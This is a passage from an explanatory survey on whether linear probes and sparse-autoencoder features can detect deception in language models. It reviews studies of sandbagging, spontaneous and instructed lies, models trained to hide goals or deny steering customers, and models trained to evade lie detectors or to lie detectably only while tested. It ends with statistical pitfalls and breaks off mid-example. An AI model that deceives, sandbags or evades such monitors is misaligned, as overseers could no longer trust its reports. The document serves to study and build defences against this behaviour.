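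A test of whether steering a deception feature makes a model honest needs a result that damaging the model couldn't produce. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, offers one, because a model that stops sandbagging should score higher. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% correctly when told to do its best and 15.6% when told to sandbag. Goodfire's features for this model include one labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage".

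If that label describes what the feature does, suppressing it should bring the sandbagging model's score back towards 58.6%. Suppression could also raise the score just by damaging the model, but not much above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The post does not establish whether suppressing deception features would work better than suppressing random ones.

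## How deception directions perform on new kinds of data

Sparse autoencoders learn from unlabelled text, which helps explain why their "deception" features can miss lies. Linear probes have an advantage because researchers fit them to examples of honesty and deception. But nobody has a dataset of the lies that safety researchers most want to catch, so a probe is useful only if it works on data unlike its training data.

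### The standard deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the most widely copied deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), using Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. Researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and in both cases insert the same statement as its reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They fit a probe to tell from the hidden states which instruction the model received. They drop the last five tokens of each statement so the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

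A reply's score is the average of its tokens' scores. To choose a threshold, the researchers score ordinary replies unrelated to deception and take the value that only 1% of them exceed.

On quite different data, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in tests that included concealing an insider trade and deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. At the 1% threshold, it reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected it, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

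Going from statements about whales to insider trading changes the wording, topic and kind of lie at once. Later tests have found many changes that make such probes fail. The table orders these changes roughly from weakest to strongest, for a probe fitted to a model that researchers told to give false answers about geography.

| What changes | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Items | New geography questions | The probe hasn't just memorised its examples |
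| Wording | Negated statements | It doesn't depend on particular phrases |
| Topic | False answers about chemistry | It doesn't depend on the subject |
| Kind of lie | Denying knowledge that the model has | It tracks something that different lies share |
| Instruction | The model has a reason to lie, but nobody tells it to | It tracks more than an instruction to lie |
| Model | A model trained to keep a secret | The method works beyond the model it was developed on |
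| Training against the detector | A model rewarded for lies that the probe misses | Lying leaves a trace that training can't easily remove |

### New items from the same dataset

Nearly every probe does well when it is trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes this way on ten datasets, and the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them.

This shows that the hidden states contain information that separates the honest replies from the deceptive ones. So if another probe fails on the same dataset, the usual reason is that its direction is wrong, not that the information is missing. But the information need not be about deception, because any other consistent difference between the two sets of replies would separate them just as well.

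### New wording and new topics

A small change in wording can make a probe fail, as Levinstein and Herrmann found with negated statements. Long, Fu and colleagues included negated statements in their training data for *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements as true or false, either honestly or deceptively, and fitted probes to predict the model's answer. The probes still worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on claims from outside the six training topics. In Gemma, accuracy varied a lot between layers for an ordinary probe, but less for one designed to separate truth from negation. The probes in this study predict which answer the model will give, so they don't detect whether it is lying.

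New topics seem to reduce probes' performance less. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

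*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a study of several small models, tested whether probes trained on lies about one subject could detect lies about others. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, and so did probes trained on the other two subjects. A probe trained on English lies did equally well in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But every lie in the topic test followed a prompt that set up a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the game rather than the lies.

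### How a perfect probe can fail

Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 when the model says something it represents as false, and 0 otherwise. The second number is 4 when the prompt sets up a fiction game, and 0 otherwise. If all the lies in the training data come from games and none of the honest answers do, the lies are at (1, 4) and the honest answers are at (0, 0). Subtracting the averages gives the direction (1, 4). Lies score 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 and honest answers score 0, so a threshold of 8.5 separates them perfectly. This works on any topic, as long as the lies still come from games and the honest answers don't.

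Suppose the model now lies to a customer, with no game in the prompt. The state is (1, 0), which scores 1, so the probe misses the lie. If the prompt for an honest reply reads slightly like a story, the state might be (0, 0.5), which scores 2 and ranks above the lie. If the model writes a short story at a user's request, the state is (0, 4), which scores 16, and the probe flags it.

Real probes fail in similar ways. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. On one part of the MASK honesty benchmark, its AUROC in Gemma 2 9B was 0.374, so it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes, the model answers truthfully, but the probe flags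 the answer, perhaps because the scenario calls for a lie.

The instruction to lie is the only difference between the honest and deceptive examples in the standard recipe, so a probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than deception. The instruction's wording explained 70.6% of the variation among the 2,000 probes. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but a probe that detected only the instruction would depend on the wording just as much. Such a probe would miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

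Deception directions may also pick up tone. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average hidden states for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones to get directions. Steering Llama 3.3 70B along one of these directions lowered its average score for disclosing an awkward fact from 0.48 to 0.20. But its answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner, so the direction may work through their style of speech.

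### New kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of whether detectors work across different kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote, in seven datasets. In some, the prompt includes an instruction or a reason to lie. In two others, researchers had trained the model to lie. Al Zami and colleagues report that the balanced accuracy of standard probes was close to chance on most of the datasets at the 1% threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged.

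Al Zami and colleagues also trained a probe on each of six datasets for Llama 3.3 70B, five from the benchmark and one of standard instruction pairs. The average AUROC was 0.983 on new items from the training dataset but 0.732 on the other five datasets. In 6 of the 30 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset, the probe did worse than chance. The probe trained on instruction pairs rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies on the benchmark's insider-trading dataset, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported an AUROC above 0.96 on their own version.

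#### When the lie and the truth use the same words

In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. The benchmark's own probe, at layer 20 of Llama's 80, had an AUROC of 0.12. A similar probe at the middle layer reached 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold. As in the fiction-game example, this is possible because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks lies above honest answers.

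Even the good ranking is hard to interpret, because 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowledge, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using the hidden states, would give an AUROC of 0.916.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The three main directions they had built from role-played characters scored 0.712 to 0.721, below the upper end of the range for random directions, 0.733. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.779. The researchers built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, and it scored 0.793. These last two results are some evidence that a probe can detect hidden knowledge, but the lies and honest replies answered different questions, so the probes may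 be detecting differences between the questions instead.

#### Lie types, depth and sparse features

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests whether better training examples, deeper layers or SAE features would help. The training data included 1,000 added examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table gives AUROCs for the paper's ordinary linear probes. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on half of the test dataset, with the model also asked whether its last response was deceptive.

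| Test dataset | Mistral Small 24B, one-fifth of the way through | Mistral, two-thirds | Ceiling for Mistral, two-thirds | Gemma 2 27B, hidden states | Gemma, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to convince a user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trained to hide that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
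| Denied knowledge of hazardous topics | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Moving to a deeper layer improved performance on two datasets but greatly reduced it on a third. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features performed no better than the hidden states they came from, although only one layer of one model was tested. This result doesn't support the hope that an SAE will isolate deception as a clean feature, and it fits the earlier finding that features with deception labels often stay inactive during lies.

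No type of lie was the best training data overall. At the earlier layer, exaggerations worked best for the first dataset in the table, fabrications for the third and omissions for the fourth. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, so the differences may partly be noise. The labels are also imperfect. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check Llama's replies in the dataset of wrong answers, and its results conflicted with 34% of the labels on lies.

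#### Where the useful information is

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on two insider-trading datasets, where the AUROC was 0.706 and 0.874, and a sandbagging dataset, where it was 0.606.

They then described each hidden state by its scores along 100 principal components, the directions in which the training data varied most. Starting with none, they added whichever component most improved performance on labelled examples from the test dataset, and stopped when no remaining component helped. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With 8 to 15 components on average, the AUROC rose by 0.22 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.23 on sandbagging, which brought it close to the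 AUROC of probes trained on the test datasets themselves.

The role-play data therefore contained a signal that carried over, but an ordinary probe mixed it with others that didn't. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components that the original probe relied on most, the probe transferred no better than before.

Choosing components this way requires labelled lies of the new kind, which an auditor usually won't have. Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe what the component represented and rate how well it would generalise. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Automatic labels can therefore help build a detector for at least some kinds of lie.

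### Lies that nobody asked for

Deployed models that lie will often do so without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama 3.1 70B. For instructed lies, the prompt contained a fact and an instruction to conceal it, either by making something up or by leaving something out. For spontaneous lies, the prompt contained a reason to lie but no instruction to. In one scenario, the model writes safety logs for a factory, and reporting an injury will bring heavy fines.

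Probes trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 98.0% on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at best 89.3% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93.4% for probes both trained and tested on spontaneous lies. That is better than most of the *Liars' Bench* results, but it depended on choosing the right layer. In one run, accuracy was 50% at layers 20 and 25, 64% at layer 30 and 87% at layer 35. An auditor without labelled spontaneous lies wouldn't know which layer to use.

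The probes were much worse at identifying the kind of lie. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified 99.5% of the honest replies in the spontaneous data, but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions.

To test whether the directions control deception, Luikham also added them to the hidden states at layers 19–32 or subtracted them. A second model rated each reply for deception from 0 to 100. The random column gives the range for six random directions, a kind of control that most of the experiments on labelled features lacked.

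| Test | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract, model has a reason to fabricate | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| Subtract, model has a reason to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
| Add, model has a reason to fabricate | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Add, model has a reason to omit | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
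| Subtract, told to fabricate | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
| Subtract, told to omit | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 |
| Add, told to be honest (fabrication score) | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |

Directions from each setting clearly had an effect in the other. This is much stronger evidence of control than DeLeeuw and colleagues got from labelled features, which failed to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in their game. The weakest result is in the first row, where the model rarely fabricated anything to begin with, so Luikham looked only at scenarios in which it had. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6% of these replies honest and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86.2% honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. The first two percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the difference between the two deception directions could easily be chance.

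The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect spontaneous lies, with a balanced accuracy of 53%. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were also almost at right angles there, with cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, compared with 0.52 and 0.44 in the replies. So a direction can change how much a model deceives even if it is little use for detecting deception at the same token.

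### New models

Researchers normally fit a new probe for each model, so moving to a new model mostly tests the recipe for fitting probes. Cooney and colleagues applied the standard recipe to 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They tested the probes on lies about trivia, using 64 prompts that encouraged lying for different reasons and 64 that encouraged honesty. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84, and accuracy tended to be higher for more capable models.

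Nyoma transferred a single probe between model families. Their hidden states aren't directly comparable, so the probe used descriptions that don't depend on each model's own coordinates. It achieved an average AUROC of 0.933 on other families, and 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed.

Probes were much worse at detecting deception in models trained to lie. On the 13 such models that Cooney and colleagues built, the standard probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75. They also designed a new probe, which reads the hidden state at the model's yes-or-no answer to a question about whether it lied. This probe's balanced accuracy fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65.

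To find out why, Cooney and colleagues took a model that had not had this training and prompted it to hide that it knew the user's gender. The standard probe still performed at chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without the training. The new probe reached 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that the training made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

### Does training on varied lies help?

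Training a probe on lies that don't share a cue, to stop it from relying on that cue, has had mixed results. When Al Zami and colleagues trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth, the average AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.850. But Moustafa and colleagues found that the full mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training data, and at the earlier layer it was the worst.

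Natarajan and colleagues tried different instructions instead. Over ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. For a fairer test, they made artificial datasets for 16 types of deception. The probe designed for each type beat the standard probe on 12 of them. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them most and build a probe for it.

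Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from role-played characters, 12 deceptive and 13 honest. On Llama, it averaged 0.899 over five *Liars' Bench* datasets, compared with 0.778 for an instruction-pair probe at the same layer. On Qwen 2.5 72B, it averaged 0.441, worse than chance.

#### A much larger dataset

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, make the best case for using varied data. They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In half of them, the final reply contradicts something established earlier. Most add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. Both honest and deceptive replies can be followed by a true or a false answer, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the conversation contains a lie or that the answer is "no". Removing such cues may matter as much as the number of examples.

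The researchers tested the probes on agents with a secret instruction to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The probes' best AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Steps before the agent started the side task counted as honest, even though the secret instruction was already present, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised false alarms.

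Performance kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 examples. On the largest models, simple linear probes usually did about as well as more complicated ones, but on Kimi K3 linear probes scored 0.89 and the best probe scored 0.98.

The probes also detected lies that the models had not been told to tell. Some models developed in China give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes detected these with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. True and false answers to such questions probably also differ in tone, so this test doesn't rule out that the probes were detecting tone rather than deception.

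A test on hidden goals was better controlled because the same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models trained to hide a goal, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid knowledge of the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that hid deliberate mistakes in mathematics. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse on such models.

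However, Hollinsworth and colleagues got almost the same result on these models without a probe. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two answers. This method's median AUROC was 0.913, and the probe's was 0.908.

One of the eight models had learned to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of these denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With free users, for whom the model behaved normally, it flagged only 2% of denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed the goal.

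### Models trained against the detector

A model that loses reward whenever a probe detects a lie can increase its reward by becoming honest or by lying in ways the probe misses. A linear probe measures only one direction, so the model might evade it just by changing how its lies score along that direction. Both outcomes appear in the title of Cundy and Gleave's 2025 paper, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

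Most other tests leave out this pressure. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models to evade their detectors, though they call doing so an important next step. Nyoma told models to make their lies sound natural so that the user would never suspect anything, and a measure of the hidden states' complexity still separated lies from truthful answers perfectly. But the models got no feedback from the detector, so they couldn't learn what it measured.

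A capable model might also recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues point out that the model could then tell lies that are easy to detect during the test and save subtler ones for real use. They know of no study that has looked for this behaviour in lie detection.

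## Chance findings, baselines and base rates

A feature unrelated to deception, or a probe that provides no information beyond what anyone could learn by reading the text, can score well in a test of deception detectors. Even a detector that works may be wrong nearly every time it flags a lie, if lies are rare enough. Simple arithmetic can reveal each of these problems.

### The best of 65,536 noise features

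Suppose a researcher has 20 deceptive transcripts, 20 honest ones and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. She measures how well each feature separates the two sets, and the best one has an AUROC of 0.88. Some of the passages that activate it most strongly mention lying, so she labels it "deception".

To judge that 0.88, imagine that every feature is pure noise. A noise feature puts the 40 transcripts in a random order, so its AUROC averages 0.5. With $n_1$ deceptive and $n_0$ honest transcripts, and no ties, the standard deviation is

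$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{41}{4800}} \approx 0.092$$

On a bell curve, a value has about one chance in 65,536 of landing more than 4.17 standard deviations above the average. The researcher looked at 65,536 features, so she should expect about one of them to get that far by luck:

$$0.5 + 4.17 \times 0.092 \approx 0.88$$

Her best feature is therefore no better than the best one expected from a dictionary of random features. The calculation assumes that the features are independent. Real features overlap, and many are inactive on all 40 transcripts, so searching a real dictionary involves fewer independent tries than the calculation assumes. But researchers often also try several layers and several ways of averaging over tokens, which increases the number of tries.

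In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a BERT language model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. When 300 film-review sentences were run through it, several directions in its hidden states still correlated "significantly" with whether the reviews were positive.

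#### Corrections and held-out data

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy for chance findings, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 65,536 features, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000008, and a feature needs an AUROC of roughly 0.94 to pass. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. *VFUSE* (2026), a study of models that work with protein structures, used it when testing 12,288 features for a link to virulence.

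*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses another method, called knockoffs, to test 512 features of a small model in a sentiment task. Each feature gets an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy does. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy, which the paper cites as a sign that the features carry real information, was measured on the training data, where noise can also raise accuracy.

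The simplest remedy is for the researcher to test her one chosen feature on new data. With 20 new deceptive and 20 new honest transcripts, a noise feature will score 0.5 on average, and between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of such tests. A feature that really tracks deception should still score high.

This works only if she picks the feature before she looks at the new data. If she tests her top ten features on the new transcripts and reports only the best score, that score will average about 0.64 even if all ten features are noise. If she retests on the same transcripts after every adjustment, they gradually become part of the data she is searching.

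Larger samples also help. With 200 transcripts of each kind, the standard deviation falls to 0.029, and the best of 65,536 noise features reaches only about 0.62.

A feature can pass a test for chance and still track the wrong thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) looked for features that distinguish reasoning from other text. In one version of the search, the researchers ranked features by AUROC and kept the top 100 that also passed a Bonferroni correction, so luck was very unlikely to explain them. But 95 of these features responded to particular tokens and could be activated by inserting those tokens into ordinary text. The researchers examined the other five and found no genuine reasoning features.

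### When 1,000 responses are only five observations

The formula for the standard deviation assumes that each transcript is independent evidence. Deception datasets rarely meet this assumption, because running one scenario 200 times is much easier than writing 200 scenarios.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 responses from five scenarios, 200 from each. Responses to the same scenario share its characters, vocabulary and reason to lie, so their scores will tend to be similar. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent responses would estimate an average equally well:

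$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of responses, $m$ is the number per scenario, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in scores due to differences between scenarios. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 responses give as much information as about 10 independent ones, and the true margin of error is ten times what the team would calculate if it ignored the scenarios. If $\rho$ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 48 independent responses. If all responses to a scenario get the same score, they are equivalent to exactly five.

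Comparing deceptive and honest responses within each scenario removes some of the variation they share. But the team presumably wants to know how well the detector will do in a new scenario, and it has only five scenarios to judge from. If the detector works in four of the five, a 95% confidence interval for the share of similar scenarios in which it would work runs from 28% to over 99%. Running each scenario another thousand times wouldn't narrow that interval.

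Clustering also makes held-out data unreliable if the team splits the responses at random. All five scenarios then appear in both the training set and the test set, and a probe can do well by recognising scenarios in which the model usually lied. *VFUSE* shows a similar problem with related proteins. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.877 with a random split, but 0.817 when the researchers kept groups of related proteins together. The reported uncertainty grew fourfold, from 0.025 to 0.10, so the random split had made the result look more certain than it was.

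### What a label has to beat

An AUROC of 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a deception probe, since almost any method that uses the responses will beat it. Several better baselines are easy to run, and each tests a different alternative explanation for the probe's score.

#### A classifier that reads only the text

The hidden states aren't needed to separate the lies from the honest replies if word counts do it equally well. The usual version of this baseline, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives more weight to rarer ones.

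One small test compared the Jacobian lens with a word-count baseline. The only source is a forum comment under a review of the lens, so it deserves less weight than a paper. The commenter fixed the analysis in advance, then used the lens to detect when a version of Qwen2.5-7B was silently following hints in its prompts. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and word counts scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the commenter had required beforehand.

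The commenter also gave the labels from the hinted prompts to matching prompts without hints, where there was nothing to detect. The lens scored 0.591 on these, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659. That interval excludes 0.5, although the comment describes the score as chance. Something about the questions apparently predicted the labels slightly, which may also account for part of the 0.746 score.

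Text baselines have done well elsewhere. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict whether an answer is correct at least as well as hidden-state probes do. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness better than the best prompt-based baseline by at most about 3 percentage points, a difference within the noise. For one group of questions, hidden states did 2.5 points worse than the baseline.

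The same paper argues that hidden states must encode whether a model will refuse a question or make up an answer, because the model's own computation determines which it does. They need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world. Deception is more like refusing or making up an answer if the model is deliberately misleading someone, and more like correctness if it is only repeating something false.

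Question difficulty can also act as a hidden cue. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. Early in a solution, hidden states added little to predictions of success beyond a baseline that included question difficulty. But they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A deception study can make the same comparison by collecting both a lie and an honest reply to each prompt, so that the prompt can't help tell them apart.

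#### Shuffled labels

A linear probe has one adjustable number for each dimension of the hidden state. With 4,096 dimensions and 40 transcripts, some direction will separate the transcripts perfectly whatever their labels, unless two of the hidden states are nearly identical. A perfect score on the training data is therefore not evidence that the hidden states encode the labels.

To measure how much of a score comes from this flexibility, researchers can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of feature and layer. In the first example, the best feature would reach about 0.88 after nearly every shuffle, so the researcher would see that her result was ordinary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such tests don't need many repetitions. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/21, which is below 0.05.

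If the model always lied in some scenarios and never in others, the researchers should shuffle the labels by whole scenario, not by individual response. Otherwise the test will treat 1,000 related responses as independent. Even then, a probe that detects only length will pass the test easily, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including length, tone and topic.

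#### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to find out whether a probe reads information from a model or memorises its own training examples. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random category, so that "cat" might always be category 7. No model could have learned these categories from language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's category.

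A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, where the categories are random. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech 97% of the time and the random categories 92% of the time, while another scores 94% and 70%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 24 for the second. The second probe's accuracy is better evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech, because that probe was less able to memorise.

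A control task for deception could randomly label each scenario "red" or "blue" and train a probe to predict the color from the responses. If the probe gets the color right on new responses from the same scenarios, it can recognize the scenarios, so its deception score on them may also come from recognizing scenarios rather than detecting deception.

#### Random directions and untrained networks

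Random directions show how much separation is possible without fitting a direction to the data. This can be a lot. For example, the best random directions reached 0.733 on identical denials of knowledge in Llama. Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, and if deceptive and honest replies differ along a high-variance direction, many random directions will pick up the difference. A fitted direction should beat nearly all random ones on data that wasn't used to fit it.

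Running the same probe on an untrained network tests whether the probe's success depends on anything the model learned. A network with random weights scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a probe can often recover which words were in the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks. The paper's main concern is results that are well above chance but typical of a random network, because correcting for the number of tests won't catch them.

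Some well-known results pass the comparison with an untrained network, including those from the model trained on records of Othello games. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes that read the state of the board from that model fail on the same network with random weights. The model must therefore have learned to keep track of the board.

Researchers who can't run a whole random network have options that need less compute, such as resetting one block or rotating the hidden states at random. Rotation is a fair test of a fixed direction, but it is useless for a probe that they refit afterwards, because the fitted direction rotates with the data.

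A labelled feature should also be compared with an ordinary probe. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the best single feature for telling known things from unknown ones had an AUROC of 0.814 (interval 0.731 to 0.898). A linear probe had 0.887 (interval 0.823 to 0.941), and the paper treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. The feature's advantage was that it came from a dictionary with labels, which is useful only if the feature's label is correct.

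### Asking the model

The last baseline is the model's own output. People often justify probes by saying that a model's hidden states contain information that its answers don't, but whether this is true depends on how hard researchers try to elicit the answer.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report a large gap between the two in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They took fifty questions with known answers, subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from the average for the right ones, and used the resulting direction to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests.

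On a set of school science questions, the direction identified the correct answer 80% of the time in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 48% for the model's own output. But the option whose text had the highest probability, adjusted for length, was counted as the model's answer. A correct answer in unusual words gets a low probability, and the prompt never lists the options together.

A stronger baseline would be to show the model all the options and let it answer with a letter, as a person taking the test would. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap is knowledge the model fails to express and how much comes from how the researchers measured its output.

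The gain was larger still on TruthfulQA, at 38 to 52 percentage points. The most familiar answer to its questions is often false, so the probability a model assigns to an answer is a poor guide to whether it is true. But the true and false answers may differ in style, for instance if the true ones are more cautious, and fifty labelled examples would be enough to find a direction that tracks this difference. Testing a classifier that is given only the answer options would show how much of the gain comes from style.

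The advantage disappeared when Armstrong and colleagues tried the direction on trivia questions where the model wrote its own answers. When they used the direction to choose among five candidate answers, the choice was correct 35.3% of the time. The model's default answer was correct 36.0% of the time, and choosing a correct candidate whenever there was one would have scored 46.7%.

#### Where hidden states do reveal more

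*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own answers. The probes classified 920 queries by the abilities needed to answer them, and got all three parts of the classification right 94.02% of the time. The model, prompted with four examples, was right 68.04% of the time. The probes also beat a baseline that used word counts. However, the probes were trained on far more than four labelled queries, so the model may have scored lower partly because it didn't understand exactly what the researchers meant by each category. Training the model on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

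*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports a cleaner test. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. The researchers chose the false positions so that the statement alone gave no clue to whether it was true, and a classifier that saw only the statement scored exactly 0.500, which is chance. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, while the strength of the model's preference for one verdict over the other scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, the hidden states held little information about the answer, and the probe correctly scored close to chance, at 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the model's preference.

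The most important case for safety is a model that knows an answer and hides it. If a question has two options and the model always lies, a probe can score well by detecting the option the model is about to give and choosing the other, without access to what the model believes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) rules this out by using more than two options, fitting the direction on questions the model answers honestly, and testing it on questions where the model conceals the answer. The accuracy of a two-option probe fell to chance under this test.

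When a model deliberately failed questions about hazardous topics, the paper's own readout scored 0.891, compared with a baseline of 0.360. On a model that had been through a procedure for removing this knowledge, the readout scored 0.300, against a baseline of 0.339, although it still worked on a control. The second result makes it much less likely that the readout picks out correct options from their wording.

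Hidden states sometimes contain information that a model's answers leave out, most clearly when the model has an incentive to withhold it. But when an answer denies a fact, other parts of the model's output may still reveal it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used such output to match their probe's performance without reading any hidden states.

### When deception is rare

Suppose a probe passes every test so far. It catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A company runs it on a million responses, 100 of them deceptive.

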